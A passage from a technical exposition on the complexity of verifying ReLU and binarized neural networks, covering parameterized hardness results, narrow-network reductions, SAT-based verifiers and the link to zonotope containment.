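Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce digits that are not the number of any variable. For example, x = 19.75 lies on the slope of the step at 20, so the leading digit comes out as 1.5 and the other digit as 4.5. In general, the digits can be any k real numbers, but the formula network never has a positive output if the formula has no solution with k true variables.

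Since the weighted problem is NP-hard for t = 2, positivity is NP-hard even with one input (d = 1). It is therefore para-NP-hard in d when the depth is unrestricted, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time for every fixed d unless P = NP. Limiting the depth alone doesn't make the problem tractable either, because positivity with one hidden layer is NP-hard when d can grow. Froese and colleagues also show that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a one-input network to within any fixed factor.

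The difficulty comes from the number of intervals on which the network behaves differently. One hidden layer with n neurons divides the line into at most n + 1 intervals, but each decoding layer splits the existing intervals again. For 1,000 variables and k = 10, there are 10^30 whole numbers to consider, and a network with 12 hidden layers can behave differently on each one.

These networks need very precise numbers. With 1,000 variables and k = 10, the largest thresholds are close to 10^30 and take about 100 bits. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have 53 significant bits, so they cannot distinguish neighbouring whole numbers of this size. The clique network from the previous section used biases of about 34 bits for a graph with 1,000 nodes. The hardness result for one input therefore depends more on exact arithmetic than the result for one hidden layer.

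The difficulty also depends on biases. A network with one input and no biases satisfies f(x) = x·f(1) for x > 0 and f(x) = |x|·f(−1) for x < 0, so we can decide positivity by evaluating it at 1 and −1. With two inputs, positivity is NP-hard even without biases. To prove this, Froese and colleagues add a second input y and modify the first layer so that its values return to 0 for large x.

### The exponent must grow with the depth

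The construction also shows that positivity with one input (d = 1) is W[t]-hard in the parameter L for every t. For each fixed t, L = k + t depends only on k, so the reduction is a parameterized one.

Under the ETH, no algorithm solves the problem in time ρ(L)·N^o(L) for any computable function ρ. With t = 2, such an algorithm would find satisfying assignments with k true variables in time ρ′(k)·N^o(k), which the ETH rules out. The clique hypothesis can again replace the ETH, because clique reduces to dominating set without changing k, and dominating set is a special case of the weighted problem with t = 2.

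For networks with one input, the factor L in the exponent of n^(Ld) is therefore necessary up to a constant. Going from 5 to 50 hidden layers can raise the running time from about N^5 to about N^50, and no algorithm avoids such growth on all networks.

### Why the product cannot become a sum

The separate lower bounds for d and L do not rule out an algorithm much faster than region enumeration. They require the exponent to grow linearly with d when L is fixed, and with L when d is fixed. A running time of N^(L+d) would satisfy both conditions. For ten inputs and ten hidden layers, its exponent would be 20, compared with 100 for region enumeration.

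To rule out this possibility, Froese and colleagues distribute the k choices over several inputs. With d inputs, each holds at most ⌈k/d⌉ digits. The network decodes all inputs in parallel in ⌈k/d⌉ hidden layers and then evaluates the formula in t more, so the total depth is L = ⌈k/d⌉ + t. The table shows the possible shapes for k = 100 and t = 2.

| Inputs d | Digits per input | Hidden layers L | L·d | L + d |
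|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 | 103 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 140 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 120 | 22 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | 110 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 102 | 103 |

All five networks encode the same search for 100 true variables, which should need an exponent proportional to k. The product L·d is always at least 100, but the sum L + d falls to 22 when the choices are spread evenly over inputs and layers.

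In general, we choose about √k inputs, so the network has about √k + t hidden layers and L + d is about 2√k. An algorithm with running time N^(L+d) would therefore solve the weighted problem with an exponent of about 2√k. That would contradict the ETH, because 2√k grows more slowly than k.

Since the same choice makes (L + d)² about 4k, any exponent that grows more slowly than (L + d)² also grows more slowly than k. So under the ETH, no algorithm decides positivity in time ρ(L, d)·N^o((L+d)²) for any computable function ρ, which rules out an exponent of (L + d)^1.9, for example. Region enumeration matches this bound up to a constant factor in the exponent, because Ld is at most (L + d)²/4. As with one hidden layer, the best constant is unknown, and an algorithm with exponent Ld/2 would not contradict these results.

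### Short certificates for violations

The hardness results give a lower bound on positivity's place in the W-hierarchy. Froese and colleagues give an upper bound by showing that positivity with one hidden layer and parameter d belongs to W[P], which means that every positive network has a quickly checkable proof of at most g(d)·log N bits.

The obvious proofs are too long. An activation pattern takes one bit for each of the n neurons, and n may be much larger than g(d)·log N. An input with a positive output consists of only d numbers, but each may have far more than log N digits.

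The proof identifies a cell of the hyperplane arrangement by listing some of its corners. Every bounded cell with an interior has d + 1 corners that span a simplex (a triangle for d = 2), and the average of these corners lies inside the cell. Each corner is the meeting point of d hyperplanes, so the proof is a list of d(d + 1) hyperplanes. To handle unbounded cells, Froese and colleagues add the 2d faces of a box large enough that every cell reaches into it.

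With two inputs and 1,000 neurons, there are 1,004 lines including the sides of the box, and identifying one takes 10 bits. The proof consists of three corners, each specified by two lines, so it takes 60 bits, compared with 1,000 for the activation pattern. To check it, an algorithm computes the corners and their average, evaluates the network at that average to find the active neurons, and solves one linear program to see whether the output is positive anywhere in the cell.

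A similar proof works for networks with one input when L is the parameter. Each linear region is an interval, and the proof lists two neurons per hidden layer, one for each end of the interval. If a layer doesn't move an end, the proof has a special symbol in place of that neuron. The proof is about 2L·log n bits long.

The small network from the section on region enumeration shows how this works for the region from 0 to ½. The first-layer neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x) set the left end at 0 and the right end at 1. On this interval, the second-layer neuron h₃ has the pre-activation 2x − 1, which is zero at ½, so the right end moves to ½ and the left end stays at 0. Evaluating the network at the midpoint, ¼, then shows which neurons are active.

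Positivity with one input and parameter L is therefore hard for every W[t] but no harder than W[P].

For two or more hidden layers with parameter d, Froese and colleagues do not prove such an upper limit, and they describe the case of two hidden layers as open. Combining the two kinds of proof seems to place every fixed depth in W[P]. We name a cell of the first layer by its corners. The average of the corners determines the active neurons, which determine the hyperplanes that the second layer forms inside the cell. We can then name a smaller cell by corners where old or new hyperplanes meet, and repeat this for each layer. In total we name about L·d(d + 1) hyperplanes, so the proof is short enough if L is fixed.

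### Does each layer correspond to one level?

W[P] is a large class, so these proofs leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. Froese and colleagues ask whether positivity with L hidden layers is complete for W[L]. If it is, each layer corresponds to exactly one level of the hierarchy. They have proved hardness, so the open question is whether the problem is in W[L].

Nobody has shown that even the case with one hidden layer is in W[t] for any t, and it could still turn out to be W[2]-hard. As a first step, Froese and colleagues suggest trying to show membership in a related hierarchy whose circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. A neuron is more like a threshold gate than an AND or OR gate, since it compares a weighted sum with a fixed value.

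If the answer is yes, some deep networks are hard to make shallower. Suppose an algorithm could convert any network with L hidden layers into an equivalent one with L − 1 hidden layers in time g(d)·poly(N). We could then decide positivity for the shallower network instead. If that problem were in W[L − 1], the original W[L]-hard problem would be too, and W[L − 1] would equal W[L]. Most researchers believe these classes differ, so completeness would be strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

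### Equivalent networks with two hidden layers

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. A shallower equivalent therefore always exists if L is at least 3, so the question about conversion concerns time and size. One hidden layer is not always enough, since it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

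Their proof relies on an earlier result that every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs is a finite sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. They therefore only need to show that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers. The pairwise method used for lattice networks takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, and researchers had conjectured that this was the minimum. Brunck and colleagues give two proofs that two layers suffice, one of them also in Lean, and report that two other groups found proofs at about the same time.

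The new networks need fractional weights with large denominators. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that computing the maximum of n numbers with integer weights requires ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. For two hidden layers, the denominators must have every prime up to about √n among their factors.

These networks may also be very large. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, points out that none of the three known constructions has been shown to have a total length polynomial in n. This alone would not prevent a conversion in FPT time. Only maxima of d + 1 functions are needed, so the size of the network for each maximum depends only on d, and an FPT algorithm's running time can depend on d in any way. The number of terms in the sum is probably the greater obstacle, because the general way to find them starts from the function's affine pieces, and a network can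 have about n^(Ld) of those.

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) shows that removing a layer without changing the function can require exponentially more width. For each fixed depth, Safran constructs a function that a network of width O(d^4) can compute, but that any network with one layer fewer needs width at least about 2^d/d to compute. Therefore, no conversion can run in polynomial time on all networks. An FPT conversion could still exist, because it would be allowed to use 2^d neurons.

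If there were an FPT conversion from networks of every fixed depth to networks with two hidden layers, positivity with two hidden layers would be W[L]-hard for every L. It could then be W[2]-complete only if all higher levels of the W-hierarchy equaled W[2].

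## Does it help if every layer is narrow?

The one-input networks in the previous section are hard to verify, but they have wide layers, because reading one digit takes a neuron for almost every variable of the formula. Limiting every layer to a few neurons makes ReLU networks easier to verify only if the depth is bounded too. For binarized networks, whose neurons output only +1 or −1, a narrow first hidden layer is enough, whatever the depth.

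Verification is FPT in width n and depth L together. The network has at most nL hidden neurons, so trying every activation pattern takes 2^(nL)·poly(N) time.

### Hiding a subset in one number

If only the width is bounded, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. We can show this by reducing from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_k add up to a target T. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, the answer is yes, since 3 + 5 = 8.

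The binary digits of the input x say which numbers to pick, so an x that starts with 0.110 picks the first two. Each hidden layer reads one digit. It receives a remainder r, which is x itself in the first layer, and computes the steep ramp

b = max(0, K(r − ½) + ½) − max(0, K(r − ½) − ½), where K = 2^k.

The ramp is 0 when r is at least 1/(2K) below ½, and 1 when r is at least 1/(2K) above ½. The network then makes three updates:

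- The new remainder is 2r − b, which moves the next binary digit into first place.
- A running sum S grows by aᵢ·b.
- A penalty Φ grows by min(b, 1 − b), which is 0 if b is a proper digit and positive if r lies on the slope of the ramp.

After k digits, the output is

f(x) = ½ − |S − T| − MΦ,

where M is larger than every aᵢ.

Six neurons per layer are enough. Three of them carry r, S and Φ, which never become negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The first layer turns a negative x into 0. Two more neurons form the ramp. The sixth is max(0, K(r − ½)), and subtracting twice its value from the sum of the two ramp neurons gives min(b, 1 − b). A last hidden layer prepares |S − T|, so the network has k + 1 hidden layers.

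For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the target 8, K = 8 and the input x = 0.8125, the network computes the following values.

| Layer | Remainder r | Digit b | S afterwards | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8125 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The output is ½, so the network is positive at this input.

### Why a positive output gives a subset

Suppose first that some subset adds up to T. We write the subset's k digits after the binary point and append a 1. In the example this gives 0.1101, or 0.8125 in decimal. The extra digit keeps every remainder at least 1/(2K) away from ½, so each layer reads its digit exactly. Then S = T and Φ = 0, and the output is ½.

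Conversely, if f(x) > 0 for some real x, then |S − T| + MΦ < ½. Rounding every b to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves each b by min(b, 1 − b), so it changes S by at most MΦ. The rounded sum is therefore less than ½ away from T. Both are whole numbers, so they are equal, and the numbers whose digit was rounded to 1 add up to T.

The penalty is necessary because a ReLU network is continuous, so its ramp must pass through every value between 0 and 1. For example, no subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 4, but the input 0.26875 produces the digits 0, 0.8 and 0, so S = 5 · 0.8 = 4. Without the penalty, the output would be ½, but with a penalty of M = 7, it is ½ − 7 · 0.2 = −0.9.

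Positivity is therefore para-NP-hard in the width, even with only one input. The network also shows that the exponent in 2^(nL) must grow with L. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT to Subset Sum turns v variables and c clauses into 2(v + c) numbers. Under the ETH, this reduction and the sparsification lemma rule out a running time of 2^o(L)·poly(N) for one-input networks of width six.

Like the other one-input networks, this one needs very precise numbers. Subset Sum is easy if the aᵢ are small, because an algorithm can list every reachable sum. In the hard instances, the aᵢ have many digits, and the network uses them as weights. The ramp's slope also doubles with each additional aᵢ.

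### How narrow is still hard?

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks of width four with one input between 0 and 1. The Subset Sum network also works with four neurons per layer if it uses three layers per digit. Three neurons still carry r, S and Φ, and the fourth computes the bends of the ramp and the penalty one after another.

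Bournez and colleagues start from 3-SAT instead. Their network checks the clauses one at a time, so it must reread the same digits for every clause, and reading a digit differently the second time would make the result wrong. Plain binary works for Subset Sum because the network reads each digit once and any sequence of zeros and ones represents a valid subset.

To make the repeated reading reliable, the construction encodes x in base 4, using only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. A number that starts with 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one that starts with 3 lies between ¾ and 1, so a continuous function can be constant on each interval and rise only in the gap between them. Binary digits leave no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number.

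Most inputs between 0 and 1 contain a forbidden digit, and the network has to detect these inputs. It applies the same small piecewise linear function v times, where v is the number of variables. The result is 0 on each of the 2^v valid codes. Because the function is continuous, the result is also 0 at some other inputs, but these all lie very close to a shorter valid code, and a filter replaces the missing digits. The network carries the result of this test on its fourth neuron and, at the end, adds it to the number of false clauses.

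The closeness matters because the later layers can greatly magnify a tiny error. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the steep parts of the test function have a width of 4^−(c² + c + 2vc + 2v + 2). With 10 variables and 40 clauses, this is 4^−2462, which takes nearly 5,000 bits to write down. The number of bits is still polynomial in the length of the formula, which is enough for the proof.

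The network's smallest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ if it isn't. A variant with a wider gap shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks of width four whose minimum is 0 from those whose minimum is close to c/8 or more. Finding even a moderately accurate minimum is therefore still hard for narrow networks.

Verification is easy when every layer has width one. Each layer applies max(0, ah + b) to a single number h, and this function either never decreases or never increases as h grows. A chain of such functions has the same property, so the output depends monotonically on the weighted sum that the first neuron computes. Two linear programs find the smallest and largest values of that sum on P, and the network reaches its maximum at one of the two. For widths two and three, the complexity is open for inputs between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that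 width two is already NP-hard.

Narrow networks are even harder to verify when they run in a loop, as when a controller's output determines its next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a fixed ReLU network of width four that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in one given box reaches another given box. This is NP-complete if the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the length of the instance. If the limit on the rounds is written in binary, so that it can be exponentially large, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a limit it is undecidable, because a looped network with four neurons per layer can simulate any computer program.

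### Treewidth does not help either

Many NP-hard graph problems become FPT if the graph resembles a tree or a path. Pathwidth measures how closely a graph resembles a path. A graph has pathwidth at most p if we can list sets of at most p + 1 nodes such that the two ends of every edge share a set and the sets containing any given node are consecutive. Treewidth is defined similarly, but with the sets arranged in a tree instead of a list, so it is never larger than pathwidth.

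A network can be viewed as a graph whose nodes are its neurons and whose edges are its nonzero weights. If every layer has at most six neurons, each pair of neighbouring layers contains at most 12 nodes, and these pairs, taken in order, form a path decomposition of the graph. The Subset Sum networks therefore have pathwidth at most 11, so verification is para-NP-hard in both pathwidth and treewidth.

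The usual algorithms fail because they would have to store too much. To colour a graph with three colours, an algorithm moves along the list and records which colourings of the current set can be extended to everything it has passed, and there are at most 3^(p+1) of these. For a ReLU network, it would have to record which combinations of values the current neurons can take, and S alone may have 2^k different values, one for each subset.

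### Binarized networks

This obstacle is a reason to look at networks whose neurons have few possible values. In a binarized network, all inputs, weights and hidden-neuron outputs are +1 or −1. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and an integer bias, then returns +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Engineers use such networks on small devices. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites savings of up to a factor of 32 in memory and 58 in computing time.

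Verification of binarized networks is FPT in the width w of the first hidden layer, regardless of the number and width of later layers. The first hidden layer has at most 2^w output patterns, and the network's output depends only on this pattern. An algorithm can therefore go through the patterns, decide for each whether some permitted input produces it, and if so evaluate the rest of the network once.

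The difficult step is deciding whether any of the 2^d input vectors produces a given pattern. Binary weights reduce the number of cases to check, because each input coordinate has a column of w weights, all +1 or −1, and there are at most 2^w types of column. Coordinates of the same type are interchangeable, so only the number of them that equal +1 matters. If a type has c_t coordinates and s_t of them are +1, the type adds 2s_t − c_t to the sum of every neuron for which its weight is +1, and subtracts the same amount from the others. The pattern is reachable exactly when some choice of whole numbers s_t between 0 and c_t gives every neuron's sum the required sign.

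This is an integer linear program with at most 2^w variables. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programming is FPT in the number of variables, so the whole procedure is FPT in w.

For example, suppose the first layer has two neurons and five inputs. Three inputs have weight +1 to both neurons, and two have weight +1 to the first and −1 to the second. Let p be the sum of the first three inputs and q the sum of the other two. The neurons' weighted sums are then p + q and p − q. p can be −3, −1, 1 or 3 and q can be −2, 0 or 2, so there are 12 cases instead of 32 inputs. If the first neuron has bias −5, it returns +1 only for p = 3 and q = 2. If the second neuron has no bias, it also returns +1 in that case, so no input produces the pattern (+1, −1).

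The method also covers the usual robustness question, in which an attacker may flip at most r inputs of a given example. We replace each input with a variable that records whether it was flipped, and multiply the corresponding column by the input's original value. The columns still contain only +1s and −1s, and the limit of r flips adds one linear inequality.

With w = 3, an image of 784 black or white pixels leads to eight integer programs with at most eight variables each. With w = 10, a program may have 1,024 variables, too many for Lenstra's guarantee to be useful in practice.

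### Which restrictions matter

In the Subset Sum network, a few real-valued neurons can distinguish 2^k subsets. A layer of w binary neurons can distinguish only 2^w cases, however many inputs it has, so the later layers of a binarized network do not make verification hard when they are narrow.

Even with two-valued neurons, verification is NP-hard when the inputs are binary and the first layer has just two neurons with arbitrary whole-number weights. One neuron tests whether the weights selected by the inputs add up to at least T, and the other tests whether they add up to at most T, so both return +1 exactly when the sum is T. The FPT algorithm fails here because every input can have a different column of weights.

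If the inputs are instead real numbers from a polyhedron, arbitrary weights are not a problem. A linear program can decide whether a pattern is reachable, and 2^w such programs are enough. Amir and colleagues use the same split in their verifier, where each binarized neuron either has a sum of at least 0 and outputs +1, or has a negative sum and outputs −1. The verifier can also handle networks that mix these neurons with ReLUs.

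A narrow layer helps only if it is the first one. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that a binarized network with one hidden layer can represent any AND of clauses. Finding an input for which such a network outputs "true" is therefore NP-hard, even though only a single neuron follows the hidden layer. This also means that small depth doesn't help.

### Compiling a binarized network

A second algorithm for a narrow first layer is slower in theory but answers more questions. It reads the inputs one at a time and keeps, for each of the w neurons, a count of how many inputs have contributed +1 so far. Each count lies between 0 and d, so at most (d + 1)^w combinations can occur at any step. If we draw a node for each combination and an arrow for each value of the next input, we get a decision diagram, a graph in which every complete set of input values follows one path to the network's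 answer.

Building the diagram takes about (d + 1)^w·poly(N) time, so this is an XP algorithm. A single pass through the diagram then counts the inputs that violate the claim, whereas solving the integer programs only shows whether there are any. For 784 inputs and w = 3, each step has at most 785³, or about 480 million, nodes.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* uses a related construction to compute SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a network's output. It translates a binarized network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables whose product gives the output. The translation takes R^W·poly(N) time, where W is the width of the whole network and R is an upper bound on the neurons' thresholds (the number of agreeing inputs a neuron needs to fire). Computing SHAP values is therefore in XP with parameter W, and FPT in W and R together. Bounding the thresholds helps because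 a neuron's count of agreeing inputs can stop at R.

### Exact verification in practice

The first layers of trained binarized networks are usually far too wide for these algorithms. Practical verifiers instead translate the network into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a satisfying assignment. The obvious translation of a network with a few hundred neurons can contain millions of clauses, because each neuron compares a sum with a threshold, which takes many ordinary clauses to express.

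Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this by modifying a solver to handle thresholds directly. For example, if a neuron is true when at least three of its five inputs agree with its weights, then it must be false once three inputs disagree. If the neuron is known to be true and two inputs disagree, the other three must agree. The solver can make both inferences with simple counters. Their system verified binarized image classifiers 338 to 2,440 times faster than a leading exact verifier did on real-valued networks of the same architecture. Part of the speedup came from training the networks to have sparse weights and low thresholds.

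Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added proofs that an independent program can check. They tested their solver on 960 robustness questions about binarized networks. In 125 of these, no violation exists, so the solver has to rule out every permitted input. For those 125 questions, the table compares their solver with CaDiCaL, a general SAT solver, and RoundingSat, which works with linear inequalities over true-or-false variables. Each program had 500 seconds per question.

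| Solver | Questions solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues | 125 | 124 |

Without producing proofs, the new solver answered each of the 960 questions within 75 seconds. Checking the proofs exposed a bug that had caused the solver to make wrong inferences about neurons.

Most of the 960 questions have a violation, but Yang and colleagues argue that knowing one exists is not very informative, because any trained network will make some errors. They therefore also estimated how many violating inputs there are. Their method adds random conditions that each halve the number of solutions, counts the few that remain, and doubles that count once for each condition. With at least 80% probability, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with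 41 for the earlier method based on clauses.

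## Why is verifying one hidden layer the same as testing whether one polytope contains another?

A network with one hidden layer and no biases corresponds to a pair of polytopes, and its output is never positive if and only if one polytope lies inside the other. Froese and colleagues proved this in 2024. Control engineers were already studying polytope containment, so algorithms and hardness proofs carry over between the two fields.

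### Zonotopes and support functions

The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. A zonotope is a Minkowski sum of line segments. If each segment runs from the origin to a vector wᵢ, called a generator, the zonotope consists of all points t₁w₁ + … + tₙwₙ with each tᵢ between 0 and 1.

The generators (2, 1) and (1, 0) give a simple zonotope in the plane. Sliding the segment from the origin to (2, 1) one unit to the right sweeps out a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 1). Sliding the parallelogram along a third generator, not parallel to the first two, would give a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, which is half the sum of the generators, because replacing each tᵢ by 1 − tᵢ reflects a point through the centre.

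The support function of a polytope P gives the largest value that y·x takes over all points y in P:

h_P(x) = max { y·x : y in P }.

If x has length 1, this number is how far P extends in the direction x. For the segment from the origin to w, the maximum occurs at one of the two ends, so the support function is max(0, w·x). A hidden neuron without a bias computes this same function.

The support function of a Minkowski sum is also the sum of its parts' support functions, because we can find a farthest point of the sum in the direction x by choosing a farthest point of each part separately. A sum of neurons max(0, wᵢ·x) is therefore the support function of the zonotope with generators wᵢ.

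### The proof in both directions

Let g be a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Positive factors can move inside the maximum, so we can rescale the weights until every output weight is +1 or −1. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope whose generators are the weight vectors of the neurons with output weight +1, and Z⁻ the one for output weight −1. Then

g(x) = h_Z⁺(x) − h_Z⁻(x).

Suppose first that Z⁺ lies in Z⁻. A maximum over Z⁺ can't exceed the maximum of the same function over Z⁻, so g(x) ≤ 0 for every x.

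Now suppose that some point y* of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻. Since Z⁻ is convex and closed, a hyperplane separates y* from Z⁻, so there are a direction x and a number b such that y*·x > b but y·x < b for every y in Z⁻. Then h_Z⁺(x) ≥ y*·x > b > h_Z⁻(x), so g(x) > 0.

Any two zonotopes also define such a network, so deciding positivity without biases and deciding non-containment are the same problem.

For example, let Z⁻ have the generators (3, 0) and (0, 1), which form a rectangle three units wide and one unit high. The parallelogram from above fits inside it, so the network

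g(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁) − max(0, 3x₁) − max(0, x₂)

is never positive. If we replace the generator (1, 0) by (1, 1), both generators of the new parallelogram still lie in the rectangle, but their sum, (3, 2), lies above it. The horizontal line at height 1.5 separates this corner from the rectangle, and its upward direction (0, 1) is an input with a positive output.

| Input x | Support function of the rectangle | Of the parallelogram with (1, 0) | g(x) | Of the parallelogram with (1, 1) | g(x) |
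|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (−1, 2) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Deeper networks also correspond to pairs of polytopes, but these need not be zonotopes. A neuron in the second layer computes

max(0, h_P − h_Q) = max(h_P, h_Q) − h_Q,

and max(h_P, h_Q) is the support function of the convex hull of P and Q together. For instance, max(0, x₁, x₂) is the support function of a triangle. One hidden layer can't compute it, because that would require two zonotopes with triangle + Z⁻ = Z⁺. Both zonotopes are symmetric about their centres, which would force the triangle to be symmetric too.

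### Enumerating the vertices

Since zonotopes are convex, Z⁺ lies in Z⁻ exactly when all vertices of Z⁺ do. A linear program can test each vertex y by checking whether y is a combination of the generators of Z⁻ with coefficients tᵢ between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues note that a zonotope with n generators in d dimensions has O(n^(d−1)) vertices, which known algorithms list in O(n^(d−1)) time, so testing containment takes n^(d−1)·poly(N) time.

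This exponent is d − 1, whereas the exponent for region enumeration with one hidden layer was d. It is lower because the vertices of Z⁺ correspond to the linear regions of its support function, and without biases all the hyperplanes that bound these regions pass through the origin. Twenty hyperplanes divide three-dimensional space into up to 1,351 regions in general, but at most 382 if they all pass through one point.

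Only the generators of Z⁺ affect the number of vertices. Each vertex is the sum of some subset of them, so p generators give at most 2^p vertices. Verifying a network with ten positive output weights and a thousand negative ones therefore takes at most 1,024 linear programs.

Containment is hard to check because of the outer zonotope, Z⁻. If we had a list of inequalities a·y ≤ β describing Z⁻, we could check each one by evaluating the support function of Z⁺ at a, which takes one pass through the generators of Z⁺. But Z⁻ is given by its generators, and the number of inequalities needed to describe it can also grow like n^(d−1).

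The lower bounds for networks also apply to containment. The clique reduction still works without biases, so non-containment is W[1]-hard in d and containment is coW[1]-hard. Under the ETH or the clique hypothesis, no algorithm decides containment in time ρ(d)·N^o(d) for any function ρ, so vertex enumeration is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. Classical hardness carried over from containment to networks instead. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that containment is coNP-hard, which, as Froese and colleagues point out, already implied that positivity is NP-hard for one hidden layer.

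### Why control engineers ask the same question

Zonotopes are convenient for tracking all the states a machine might be in. Suppose a robot's state changes from s to As + e in each time step, where A is a fixed matrix and e is an unknown disturbance from a zonotope D. If the possible states fill a zonotope S, then after one step they fill AS + D, which is also a zonotope. Its generators are those of S multiplied by A, together with those of D. If D has three generators, thirty steps add only 90.

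Containment tests use these lists to prove guarantees. If AS + D lies in S, a robot that starts in S never leaves it, and engineers call S an invariant set. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) also lists fault detection and the search for fixed points in reachability analysis as applications. At a fixed point, another step adds no new states, so the computation can stop.

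Here, d is the number of state variables. With six variables, such as position and velocity in three directions, a zonotope with 100 generators can have up to 151 million vertices. With twelve, the usual number for a quadrotor, it can have up to about 2.9 · 10^14.

### A test with one linear program

Engineers often use a test that may miss containment but never reports it wrongly. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, try to write every generator of the inner zonotope as a combination of the outer generators. If the two centres coincide, the test succeeds when, for each outer generator, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most 1. Every point of the inner zonotope is then also a permitted combination of the outer generators.

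In the example, (2, 1) = ⅔·(3, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and (1, 0) = ⅓·(3, 0). The coefficients of (3, 0) and those of (0, 1) each add up to 1, so the parallelogram lies in the rectangle. If the centres differ, twice their difference counts as one more inner generator. For the parallelogram with (1, 1) in place of (1, 0), this extra generator is (0, 1), and the coefficients of (0, 1) add up to 3.

Kulmburg and colleagues define r as the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must be scaled about its centre to contain the inner one, so containment holds exactly when r ≤ 1. Here r = 3, because the rectangle must be scaled by 3 to reach the corner (3, 2), and the test finds this value exactly.

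In general, the linear program only gives an upper bound on r. The bound is usually close, and Sadraddini and Tedrake found it hard to construct by hand a case in which containment holds but their test fails to detect it. *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, offers two alternatives, a search through the vertices and random tests that confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability.

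### The best factor known for approximate containment

*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) credits Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff with a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates r to within a factor of O(√n), where n is the number of generators. The paper's own randomized algorithm achieves O(√(d/log d)), which doesn't depend on n. It needs the generators of the inner zonotope Z, but the outer body Q can be any convex set with the origin in its interior, as long as a membership oracle can tell whether a given point lies in Q. If Q is a zonotope, a linear program can serve as the oracle.

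If Z doesn't lie in Q, some inequality a·y ≤ β holds throughout Q but fails somewhere in Z. The algorithm isn't given a, so it has to find points of Z that extend far in an unknown direction. For a cube, random corners do quite well. Take the cube [−1, 1]^d with d = 10,000, and let a = (1, …, 1). The largest value of a·y is 10,000. At a random corner, |a·y| is typically about 100, but the best of a million random corners reaches about 490. Taking the best of polynomially many samples improves the approximation factor from √d to √(d/log d).

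In other zonotopes, a few long or similar generators can dominate the random choice. To prevent this, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Change coordinates so that the generators are spread about evenly over all directions (an approximate Lewis position).
2. Draw a random direction z from a Gaussian distribution and record a point of Z that extends towards z.
3. Shorten the generators that are strongly aligned with z, and change coordinates again to even out the rest.
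4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for O(log log d) rounds.

For any fixed a, such a run finds a point far enough in that direction with probability at least about 1/(d·log⁴ d), so polynomially many runs are enough. The algorithm tests all recorded points with the oracle. If any of them lies outside Q, then Z doesn't lie in Q. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that Z lies in Q enlarged by the factor O(√(d/log d)), and this report has a small probability of being wrong.

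An earlier approach first replaced the generators with O(d log d) new ones that form nearly the same zonotope, and reached only O(√d). Eisenbrand and colleagues say that their first version reached √d/(log d)^(1/4) and they used ChatGPT to develop the adaptive rescaling.

No algorithm that makes polynomially many oracle queries can do better by more than a constant factor. Khot and Naor proved this for the cube in 2007, and Eisenbrand and colleagues extended it to every full-dimensional zonotope. The bound doesn't apply to algorithms that read the generators of an outer zonotope, though none with a better factor is known. These algorithms still face a limit, because certain matrix norms can be computed by testing zonotope containment. Approximating some of these norms to within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)), for any ε between 0 and 1, would make every NP problem solvable in only slightly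 more than polynomial time. This factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of d, so there is still a large gap between it and the best known factor.

### Why this does not approximate the network's maximum

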